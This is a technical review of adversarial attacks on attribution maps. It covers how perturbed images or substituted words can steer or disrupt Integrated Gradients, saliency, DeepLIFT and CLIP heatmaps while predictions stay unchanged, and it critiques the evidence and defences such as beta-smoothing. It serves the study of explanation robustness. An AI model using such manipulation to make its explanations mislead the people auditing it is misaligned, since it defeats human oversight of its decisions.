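The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues disrupt an attribution map but give the attacker little control over what replaces it. Even their targeted version only concentrates the scores in a chosen region. In "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame", Dombrowski and colleagues took on the harder task of finding a perturbed image whose map matches, pixel by pixel, a target map chosen by the attacker.

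A perturbation can disrupt an attribution map without steering it towards the attacker's target. Suppose a map of four pixels has normalised scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the target is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). A perturbation that changes the scores to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) disrupts the map, because the pixel that ranked first no longer does. But the squared distance to the target is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, the same as before the attack.

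A steered map is also more dangerous to a reader because it can look like a sensible explanation, while a disrupted map may look odd enough to raise suspicion. Dombrowski and colleagues opened their paper with a less subtle demonstration, in which the target map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

### The attack on six methods

The attacker starts from an image x and a target map t, and adjusts a copy x̃ of the image by gradient descent to make the following sum small:

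$$\mathcal{L} = \|I(\tilde{x}) - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|P(\tilde{x}) - P(x)\|^2$$

I is the attribution method and P(x) is the vector of all class probabilities. The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the prediction where it was, and γ balances the two. The second term is stricter than the condition Ghorbani and colleagues used, because it preserves every class probability and not just the label. But the sum doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues only kept the pixel values valid during the search and measured afterwards how similar the two images were.

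They attacked gradient saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients (IG) and three methods that pass scores backwards using modified rules. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values at each nonlinearity, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output with its own rule at each layer, and pattern attribution first multiplies the weights by learned patterns. They did not attack DeepLIFT.

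For each method, they ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images with VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The target was the map the same method gave for a second image, so a picture of a dog might receive the explanation of a cat. On the original ReLU network, all images kept their predicted class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001 for every method.

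They repeated the attack on three other ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and reported similar results, but they measured only the gradient method on those networks. Another test, on CIFAR-10, used LRP. The evidence that an attacker can manipulate IG maps therefore comes only from VGG-16.

### How closely the attack could steer Integrated Gradients

Dombrowski and colleagues report that the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods on all three similarity measures. They give each method's values only as box plots and don't rank the methods. The experiment shows that attackers can manipulate IG maps, but it is weak evidence about whether IG maps are harder to manipulate than gradient saliency maps.

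Ranking the methods from these results would also have needed care, because the attacks on IG ran for 500 steps and those on the other five methods for 1,500, with different step sizes. The attack also sets no fixed limit on how much the image can change, so one method's map could match its target closely only because the search had changed the image more. A fair comparison would have to fix either the size of the perturbation or the closeness of the match.

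Completeness gives IG little protection from steering. Dombrowski and colleagues compare maps after taking absolute values and scaling them to sum to 1, so large positive and negative scores can cancel in the original sum while their absolute values form any pattern. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ may give more protection. Where a pixel nearly equals its baseline value, a high score requires either a very large average gradient or a visible change to the pixel. This should make some targets harder to reach for IG and gradient times input than for saliency, though these experiments didn't measure that difference.

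*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, published by the same group a year later, gave readable figures, but for random noise instead of an attack. The group added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and correlated each image's attribution maps with and without the noise. A correlation of 1 means the noise left the pattern unchanged.

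| Method | Mean correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.91 |

IG is more stable than gradient saliency here, which agrees with the ranking of Ghorbani and colleagues. But gradient times input, which does not average gradients, already accounts for 0.12 of the 0.21 difference between them. This control, which the 2017 experiment lacked, suggests that more than half of IG's lead can come from multiplying by the input. The standard deviation across images was about 0.12 for each of the three methods, so the order may well differ for individual images.

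### Surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how much such an attack can change a gradient map. All inputs that give the network the same output form a surface, just as places at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so it is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output exactly constant has to move the input along the surface, and the gradient then turns only as fast as the surface bends.

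For example, the surfaces of constant output for F = x₁² + x₂² are circles, and a circle of radius R has curvature 1/R. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. Moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

With many inputs, the surface can bend by a different amount in each direction, and these amounts are called its principal curvatures. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, which changes the scale of a saliency map but not its pattern. For a network with softplus nonlinearities and two nearby inputs x and x̃ with equal output, the theorem states that

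$$\|n(\tilde{x}) - n(x)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(x,\tilde{x})$$

Here λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs, β is the sharpness of the softplus, and C depends on the network's weights.

The proof has four steps:

1. Differentiating the network twice shows that the size of its Hessian is at most β times a constant C̃, which is built from the sizes of the weight matrices.
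2. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. (For the circle, the Hessian contributes 2 and the gradient has length 2R, which gives 1/R.)
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some positive number c in the neighbourhood, no curvature can exceed βC̃/c.
4. Each short stretch of the route turns the gradient by at most the greatest curvature times its length, and adding up the stretches gives the bound.

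If the surface is folded, two images that look the same can be close in straight-line distance but far apart along the surface, and the theorem then allows their maps to be very different.

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit. The function max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section shows why. Its output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), which lie on either side of a right-angled corner in the contour line. The path between them along the contour is only 0.02 long, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

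A fixed ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions and therefore a finite number of gradients, so an attacker can change its gradient map only by a bounded amount. Sarpong and Commey write that the change in a ReLU network's map can be made arbitrarily large, which is too strong a claim for gradient maps.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the change, so high curvature allows a large change but doesn't prove that an attacker can find one. The constant C is a product of weight sizes over many layers, so it may be far larger than the curvature of a trained network. The bound also divides by c, which makes it weakest where the output is nearly flat, because a small change can redirect a very short gradient.

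It also covers only the gradient method. IG averages gradients at points between the baseline and the input, and most of these points have different outputs and so lie on different surfaces. A perturbation that keeps the output constant at the input can still change it at those points, so the curvature of one surface cannot limit the change in an IG map.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* drops the requirement that the output stay exactly the same. If H* is the largest size the Hessian reaches anywhere, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of any curve joining the original and perturbed inputs. The curve no longer has to stay on a surface of constant output, so it can be a straight line whose length is the size of the perturbation. This bound still applies to the gradient rather than IG. The nearest result for IG is the Lipschitz bound of Lundstrom and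 colleagues, which has one term for the slope and another for how fast the gradient changes. For a softplus network, the first step of the proof above limits the second term to a multiple of β, so a smaller β tightens part of the IG bound too.

### β-smoothing

Since the bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing attributions on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small β replaces every ReLU. They call this β-smoothing and find that a β of around 1 works well. The original network still makes the prediction, so its accuracy doesn't change and it needs no retraining.

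The corner of max(x₁, x₂) shows the effect. If a network computes the function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the maps on either side of the corner are as follows, with a baseline of (0, 0) for IG:

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Gradient, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |
| IG, ReLU | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
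| IG, β = 1 | (0.501, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.501) |

Averaging along the path did not protect IG in this case because the ridge runs through the baseline. Smoothing rounds off the ridge along its whole length, so it helps IG as much as it helps the gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues report that lowering β on manipulated images recovered the original maps for all six methods they considered, including IG. They also tested an attack that targets the smoothed map directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could do. For all six methods, the manipulated maps ended up further from their targets than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more visible.

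The second result warrants some caution because, for most of the methods, the attack on the smoothed map ran for 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for the original attack, and used smaller steps. A smooth function is easier to search, so 500 steps may have been enough, but a longer attack would have shown whether they were.

β-smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad. For one unit, ReLU(z), the average slope over many noisy copies of z is simply the share of copies that land on the positive side. If the noise has the density

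$$p_\beta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

which resembles a normal distribution, that share is σ(βz), exactly the slope of softplus. Smoothing the nonlinearity and averaging over noise therefore give the same answer for this unit.

Dombrowski and colleagues state the result for a unit with any number of inputs. However, the match is only approximate for several inputs, because their proof assumes that a weighted sum of such noise terms has the same kind of distribution as each term, which is only approximately true. They have no theorem for deep networks, but they observed that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad give similar-looking maps and resist attack about equally well. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs both passes for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies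 of the input.

The drawback of β-smoothing is that the map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. At (3, 1), max(x₁, x₂) depends only on x₁, but with β = 1 the smoothed gradient is (0.88, 0.12). Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps look more like those of LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution as β falls. Recovering the original map after an attack is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the smoothed map is faithful to the ReLU network.

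### Steering DeepLIFT without the network's gradients

The attack on VGG-16 required full access to the network. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) assumed in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that the attacker sees only the outputs and the attribution map for each image submitted. They minimised the same two-term sum with an evolutionary search, which tries many random variations and moves towards the ones that score best. They tested saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT, but not IG, with 100 pairs of images for each combination of method, network and dataset.

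All the images kept their labels. Plain gradients were the easiest to manipulate on every network, and guided backpropagation was the hardest on most. On Inception-v3, DeepLIFT was about as easy to manipulate as LRP and gradient times input. This fits the idea that much of DeepLIFT's advantage over saliency comes from the factor it shares with gradient times input.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that attackers can change explanation maps at will, but their results support this less firmly. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the manipulated map and the target was 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 queries and still 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000. These errors look tiny because each pixel's score is tiny. If the scores of a map sum to 1, as they do in the work of Dombrowski and colleagues, the average score over 50,176 pixels is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than the root-mean-square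 error of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ after 50,000 queries. The manipulated maps may well look convincing, as the published examples do, without matching the target closely at each pixel. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also found that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing.

These two steering experiments can't rank IG against DeepLIFT, since each includes only one of them.

### A one-step attack from 2025

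Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, tested an attack on Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and saliency maps, but it disrupts the maps without producing a chosen one. The attack needs only the model's predictions and explanations, and works in a single step by faintly blending another image into selected parts of the original. They ran it on two networks trained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. For DeepLIFT they used DeepLIFT SHAP, the version that averages over several baselines.

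They measure the effect as the sum of the absolute changes in the scores divided by the sum of the absolute original scores. Identical maps give 0%, doubling every score gives 100%, and moving all the scores to other pixels gives 200%, so the measure includes changes in scale as well as pattern. The table compares one fairly weak blend, applied to 1% or 20% of the candidate features, with random noise at matching settings.

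| Network and method | Attack, 1% | Noise, 1% | Attack, 20% | Noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency | 34.0% | 30.3% | 68.9% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-18, IG | 21.8% | 25.1% | 71.5% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8% | 21.8% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B16, saliency | 37.2% | 16.6% | 84.7% | 49.2% |
| ViT-B16, IG | 23.8% | 8.2% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4% | 21.6% | 129.3% | 68.7% |

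On the transformer, IG changed least and DeepLIFT SHAP changed most, which agrees with the 2017 ranking of those two methods. On ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP changed slightly less than IG at both settings, and IG changed more than saliency at 20%. The type of network thus affects which method looks most stable, and IG's advantage over DeepLIFT doesn't hold for every convolutional classifier.

On ResNet-18, random noise changed the IG and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did when only 1% of the features were involved. With more features, the attack changed the maps more, but it also altered the images more by the researchers' own measure of visual similarity, which may explain part of the difference. On the transformer, the gap between the attack and the noise was much wider. For IG at the 20% setting, the attack had more than twice the effect of the noise.

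To track the prediction, Pesce and colleagues measure the average change in the model's confidence in its original class. For IG at the 20% setting, this change was about 3 percentage points on both networks, and it exceeded 10 points only with strong blends. The average doesn't show how many images kept their label, so this check is looser than the one in the steering experiments.

### Heatmaps of a vision-language model

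The most recent of these attacks, in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), targets a different kind of explanation, the heatmaps of the model CLIP. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space and labels an image with the text whose vector is closest. Its heatmaps show how similar each patch of the image is to a given text. The attacker chooses a misleading text and tries to move the heatmap towards it. In one example, the model still labels the image "bench", but the heatmap has moved to the wall.

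They tested three sizes of CLIP on photographs from ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The attack uses the model's gradients, so it needs considerable access to the model, although the paper's introduction claims that it needs no access to the parameters or architecture. They did not test IG. They dismiss gradient-based attributions, including IG, as often unstable on vision transformers, but they did not measure this instability.

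Babadi and Karimipour measure the overlap between the highest-scored patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Converted to top-k intersection, the averages are 62–71% on ImageNet, 71–76% on MS-COCO and 84–93% on Flickr30k. Most of the top patches therefore stayed on top, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated". The overlap also measures only how much a heatmap differs from the original, so it can't show whether the heatmap reached the attacker's target.

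The largest change in any probability was 0.004 or less on average, but this is weak evidence that the prediction was stable. In a comparison on two MS-COCO examples, ordinary attacks that flipped the label changed the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Checking whether the label changed is therefore more informative, and the new attack left it unchanged in both examples.

When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the objective that steers the heatmap, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the heatmap moved more without the steering term than with it. Their text describes the opposite result. The drop casts doubt on whether the steering term causes the shift, because removing it should have raised the overlap. The study is reasonable evidence that small perturbations can disturb CLIP's heatmaps, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can choose where the heatmaps move.

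## Later comparisons of Integrated Gradients with other methods

Ghorbani and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients (IG) first of three methods on two convolutional networks. Other researchers have since compared attribution methods using different networks, perturbations and measures. Under attack, IG usually still outperforms the plain gradient, but methods that average over random noise often outperform IG. Tests that include DeepLIFT give conflicting results on whether it or IG is more stable.

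### Averaging along a path or over noise

Wang and colleagues attacked saliency maps, IG, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient, a variant of SmoothGrad that draws noise uniformly from a fixed range instead of from a normal distribution. They left out DeepLIFT because it works on fewer kinds of network.

They tested the convolutional network ResNet-20 on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and the Flower photo dataset, and the deeper ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran the top-k attack from the 2017 experiment and a version of the steering attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixel levels. Each attack ran for 50 steps, compared with 300 in 2017.

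According to the supplement, the method they label "saliency map" is gradient times input, and they also multiplied SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient by the input. IG had a baseline of zeros, so all four methods include the input as a factor. The comparison therefore controls for multiplication by the input, which the 2017 experiment did not.

Besides the measures from 2017, they used cosine distance, which is 0 when one map is a positive multiple of the other and 1 when the two maps are at right angles. They combined the four budgets into one number, the area under the curve of each measure against the base-2 logarithm of the budget. The logarithm runs from 1 to 4, so a measure that stayed at 1 throughout would score 3. Dividing by 3 turns the numbers back into averages, which are as follows for the top-k attack:

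| Dataset and measure | Gradient times input | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-20 intersection | 17% | 28% | 25% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Flower, top-80 intersection | 32% | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| Flower, rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, top-1,000 intersection | 24% | 35% | 46% | 51% |
| ImageNet, rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
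| ImageNet, center shift in pixels | 7.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

IG was more stable than gradient times input in 23 of 24 comparisons across three datasets, two attacks and four measures. The exception was the center shift on CIFAR-10 under the top-k attack. Multiplying by the input therefore can't account for all of IG's lead over the gradient. Averaging along the path either makes the map steadier or makes the attacker's search harder.

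On CIFAR-10 and Flower, IG had the highest rank correlation of the four methods under both attacks. On ImageNet, it came third on every measure under both attacks, behind the two methods that average over noise.

I would not put much weight on the 98% for Uniform Gradient on CIFAR-10. Almost all of its 20 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 20, but its rank correlation was no better than that of gradient times input, and its center of mass moved slightly further. These results are compatible, but they make the intersection a poor summary of how stable the map was.

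For the function max(x₁, x₂), SmoothGrad's averaging over noise makes attributions more stable than IG's averaging along a path. With a baseline of (0, 0), moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), across the ridge where x₁ = x₂, shifts the whole IG attribution from x₁ to x₂. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 places about half of its noisy copies on each side of the ridge for both inputs. Before multiplication by the input, its scores only move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of a blurred copy of the network, in which the ridge is rounded off.

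The four methods ranked differently on a second ResNet-50, which had been trained adversarially to resist small changes designed to make it misclassify. IG led on every measure under both attacks, except for one three-way tie on cosine distance. Under the top-k attack, IG kept 85% of its top 1,000 pixels on average, compared with 77% for SmoothGrad and 74% for the other two. A plausible reason is that adversarial training had already smoothed the network near its images, leaving less for SmoothGrad's noise to smooth.

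### Attacks transferred from saliency maps

An attacker may not know which attribution method a user will choose, or may want to avoid the computation needed to attack IG. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how perturbations they had designed against the saliency map alone affected the other methods, using 200 ImageNet images and the ordinary ResNet-50.

The transferred perturbations did at least as much damage to IG as the direct attack had done:

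| Measure on IG maps | Direct attack on IG | Attack designed for saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1,000 intersection | 35% | 34% |
| Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Center shift in pixels | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Cosine distance | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily to IG than to methods that smooth the network's surface. Under the transferred attack, SmoothGrad kept 47% of its top pixels and Uniform Gradient kept 51%.

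I think the table also casts doubt on the direct attack. An attacker who targets IG could always reuse a perturbation designed for saliency, so a good search against IG should do at least as well. The direct attack did slightly worse on all four measures. The image samples differed in size, so the small gaps may be chance, but 50 steps of searching against IG clearly gained very little over reusing the saliency perturbations. This supports the suspicion that IG looks more robust in attack experiments partly because the search works less well against it.

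The direct attacks on SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient were also weak. On ImageNet, they lowered the top-1,000 intersection by at most one or two percentage points more than the transferred perturbations did. The ranking of the four methods therefore reflects their robustness to fairly weak attacks. The experiment also had no random-noise control, so it can't show how much of the damage random perturbations of the same size would have caused.

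### Small shifts and random noise

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue that the usual robustness measures make attributions look more fragile than they are, because they penalise even shifts of a pixel or two. They report that under these measures, random noise can appear as strong as a deliberate attack.

Their alternative gives credit for near misses. Let S be the k highest-scored pixels before the perturbation and T the k highest-scored pixels after it. Instead of counting the pixels that are in both sets, they count how many pixels of S lie within w pixels of some pixel in T, horizontally and vertically:

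$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

Here N_w(T) contains all pixels in the square window around each pixel of T. The window is 3 × 3 for w = 1 and 7 × 7 for w = 3. A second version swaps S and T. With w = 0, both versions equal the ordinary top-k intersection.

On one flower photograph, the top-k attack left 14% of IG's top pixels in place. Counting pixels within two pixels of each other as matches raised the share to 62% when matched in one direction and 40% in the other. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attack left about 40% of IG's top 100 pixels in place, but over 90% of the original top pixels had a new top pixel within one pixel of them.

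Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the top pixels often cluster in one small part of an image even when several parts matter. They propose a greedy selection that takes the highest-scored pixel, excludes its neighbours, and repeats with the pixels that remain. For the same flower photograph, this selection raised their best score to 95%.

The criticism of top-k intersection is sound, but the new measures need a comparison with chance. If two unrelated sets of 100 pixels were scattered over a 784-pixel MNIST image, about 13% of one set would also be in the other, but about 70% would be within one pixel of a member of the other set. A score above 90% on the new measures is therefore less impressive than it looks next to a top-k intersection of 40%. On a 224 × 224 image with k = 1,000 and w = 3, the chance level for scattered pixels is about 63%. Greedy selection raises the chance level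 because it spreads the pixels out. Real attributions are clustered, which lowers it, so a fair chance level would have to come from unrelated attribution maps of real images.

A survey gives the new measures a little further support. Participants saw two attribution maps for a flower image, one made after a perturbation, without knowing which was which. About 70% of the answers agreed with the new measure and 30% with top-k intersection. But Kamath and colleagues counted an answer as agreement with the new measure if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the perturbed one. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k intersection. If participants had picked among these four outcomes at random, 75% of answers would have favoured the new measure.

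#### A direct comparison under random noise

In the same paper, Kamath and colleagues compared saliency, DeepLIFT and IG directly by applying the random-sign perturbation from the 2017 experiment to ImageNet images on two versions of ResNet-50. The last column uses the greedy selection.

| Training and method | Top-k intersection | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
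| Ordinary, saliency | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Ordinary, DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Ordinary, IG | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| Adversarial, saliency | 17% | 72% | 80% |
| Adversarial, DeepLIFT | 56% | 97% | 90% |
| Adversarial, IG | 19% | 73% | 86% |

On the ordinary network, saliency ranks first and IG last by top-k, the reverse of what a reader of the 2017 paper would expect. Allowing for small shifts doesn't change this order. With the spread-out selection, the three methods are within about two percentage points of each other, and I would treat them as equal given the high chance level. On the adversarially trained network, DeepLIFT is far ahead and IG is only slightly better than saliency.

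This comparison uses random noise, which is not optimised to change attributions. It fills a gap because Ghorbani and colleagues did not report separate figures for the three methods in their own noise control. The results suggest that IG's lead in 2017 may not extend to unoptimised perturbations.

The methods rank differently in other noise tests. IG was more stable than saliency in the 2020 test on CIFAR-10 by Dombrowski's group. That test used smaller images and compared whole maps instead of the top pixels. Pesce and colleagues got mixed results in their noise tests on ResNet-18.

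The figures for the adversarially trained network are also hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they found that an average of 85% of IG's top pixels remained among the top pixels after an attack, while Kamath and colleagues found that only 19% did after random noise. An attack should do at least as much harm as noise of the same size, so the networks, the perturbation sizes or the ways of computing the maps must have differed. Until someone finds out which, the order of methods within each study is more informative than the percentages.

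*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect DeepLIFT to be stable under small changes. It treats a DeepLIFT attribution as a fixed matrix multiplied by the difference from the baseline, as long as no neuron switches on or off. This is exact only for neurons that are in the same state at the baseline and at the input. In the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, the Rescale multiplier changes with the input even while the neuron stays off. The change is smooth, which may make DeepLIFT more robust than saliency maps but doesn't distinguish it from IG. The argument doesn't explain DeepLIFT's large lead on the adversarially trained network.

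### Comparing images with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues think that tests using attacks or noise compare the wrong images, because two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise of at most 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased the share to 85%.

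Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares an image x with similar images x̃ that get the same predicted class and nearly the same logit for that class:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\,\|I(x) - I(\tilde{x})\|_2\,\big]$$

Here I is the attribution method, and a lower value means a more stable attribution. The measure averages over similar images, so it describes typical changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

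To produce the similar images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained a separate GAN for each image, on about 1,500 copies of it. This took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a larger chest X-ray. They also added a training term for the logit, which they let differ by up to 5.

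As printed, the extra term works against the stated aim. It is positive while the generated image's logit is less than 5 below the original's, and zero once the gap reaches 5, so the generator reduces the term by lowering the score instead of keeping it the same. Another term preserves the predicted class, and the researchers report that the gaps are spread over the permitted range rather than concentrated at 5. Even so, many of the "similar" images may have noticeably lower class scores, and an attribution that explains the score should change too.

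They ran the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays of healthy people and patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia. For each dataset, they trained one network well (84% to 99% accuracy) and another badly (57% to 77%). The methods included saliency, gradient times input, IG, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and LRP.

Kiourti and colleagues rank SmoothGrad second for stability and place IG and gradient times input among the less stable methods. They show DeepLIFT's results only in bar charts and do not say how it ranks against IG, so the study does not clearly establish which of the two is more stable.

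Their main argument for the new measure is that it ranked the methods in the same order on the well-trained and badly trained networks. The older sensitivity measure moved IG from last place to fourth on CIFAR-10 and guided backpropagation from third to last on the chest X-rays. They take the steadier order as a sign that their measure reflects the attribution method and not the quality of the network.

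#### The problem of units

A consistent order could also come from differences in scale. The formula measures the distance between the raw maps, and the paper describes no step that brings the maps of different methods to a common scale. Gradients and IG scores have different units, so changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 would make the saliency map look 255 times more stable and leave IG's result the same. A difference in scale can persist on both good and bad networks, so it could keep the order the same whether or not the methods differ in stability.

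A linear model shows how misleading this can be. Let F = 3x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), and move the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5). The saliency map is (3, 1) for both inputs, so the distance between the two maps is 0. The IG scores change from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.8, 0.5), a distance of 0.3. IG is less stable by this measure, but its scores changed only because the output rose by 0.3, and IG attributed the whole rise to x₁, the feature that caused it.

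Averaging can lower the distance in a similar way. When gradients at the noisy copies point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical gradient. Two short maps are close together even if their patterns are completely different. This may have helped SmoothGrad rank second. IG, DeepLIFT and gradient times input share the same units, so the measure is better suited to comparing them with one another than with saliency or SmoothGrad.

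Other researchers avoid the problem by removing the scale. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of IG, divides each map by its Euclidean length before comparing it with others, so that the result reflects the structure of the explanation. It then takes the largest change over ten random perturbations, scaled by the size of each perturbation. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, and *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* cites earlier work that recommends it because the direction of an attribution matters more than its magnitude. Scale doesn't affect the rank correlations, top-k intersections and cosine distances of Wang and colleagues either, so their comparison of methods is more trustworthy on this point.

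#### Stability against faithfulness

Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity. Like Ancona and colleagues, they removed random groups of features and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of each group's scores. Each group contained 1,500 features for the X-rays and about 750 or fewer for the smaller images. IG and gradient times input did well on this test, and SmoothGrad did worst. They ask whether stability and faithfulness trade off against each other.

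The linear model suggests that part of this pattern comes from the two tests themselves. In that model, the IG scores of any group of features add up to exactly the amount by which the output falls when the group returns to the baseline, so IG is perfectly faithful. The saliency map is the same for every input, which makes it perfectly stable, but it ignores how far each feature is from its baseline, so it generally predicts the fall less well. The tests therefore show a trade-off between stability and faithfulness even in a model whose behaviour is the same everywhere. A real trade-off may still exist in deep networks, but a test for it would have to compare methods that measure the same quantity on the same scale.

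### Text classifiers

An attacker has to replace words in a text, because a word can't be shifted by 3% of its range. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked saliency, IG and attention weights, which some text networks use internally to decide how much each word influences the others. They trained six kinds of network, from small convolutional networks to transformers such as BERT, on five datasets of news articles and reviews. They did not test DeepLIFT.

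Their attack first blanks out each word in turn to find the words that most affect the attribution. Starting with the most influential, it tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech for each word and keeps the one that changes the attribution most without changing the predicted label. The attacker needs only the network's outputs and attributions.

IG scores were easy to disrupt. In one news item, replacing a few words, such as "location" with "places" and "rumsfeld" with "clinton", lowered the correlation between the original and new IG scores to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the correct category fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. However, replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton" changes the meaning, so a reader might notice it, and a change in the explanation could be legitimate.

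Ivankay and colleagues report that no type of network was significantly more robust than the others for saliency and IG, while the attention weights of transformers seemed more robust. They plot the results for saliency and IG but don't say which of the two is more robust. A ranking would have to account for how they computed each word's score. They added up absolute gradients over all the numbers that represent the word for saliency, but signed values for IG. Signed values can cancel, so a modest change in the individual values can produce a large relative change in the word's score.

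Some of the same researchers addressed the question of meaning in a follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), which divides the change in the attribution by the change in the text. By this measure, an attribution that changes only under an awkward rewrite counts as more robust than one that changes under a natural rewrite. Their attack uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the context. In "press the delete key", replacing "press" with "hit" lowered the correlation between the attribution maps to −0.05 without changing the predicted label.

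The follow-up tested the same three methods as the first study, and its prose again doesn't rank saliency against IG. Its main result is that the new attack found less stable attributions than the earlier attack for almost all combinations of network and method. For text models, then, there is good evidence that attackers can disturb IG, but no clear evidence that it is harder to disturb than saliency.

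### The orders side by side

The table lists the methods in order of stability for each study that compared them on images, including the tests from earlier sections. It leaves out methods such as LRP and guided backpropagation. None of these studies used tabular data, such as the attributes in a loan application, so the orders may not hold for such data.

| Study | Network and data | Perturbation and measure | Order, most stable first |
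|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | SqueezeNet on ImageNet; a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | Attacks; top-k intersection, rank correlation, center shift | IG ahead of DeepLIFT and saliency |
| *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* | CIFAR-10 | Random noise; correlation of maps | IG, gradient times input, saliency |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and Flower | Attacks; four measures | Varies by measure; IG ahead of gradient times input in 15 of 16 comparisons |
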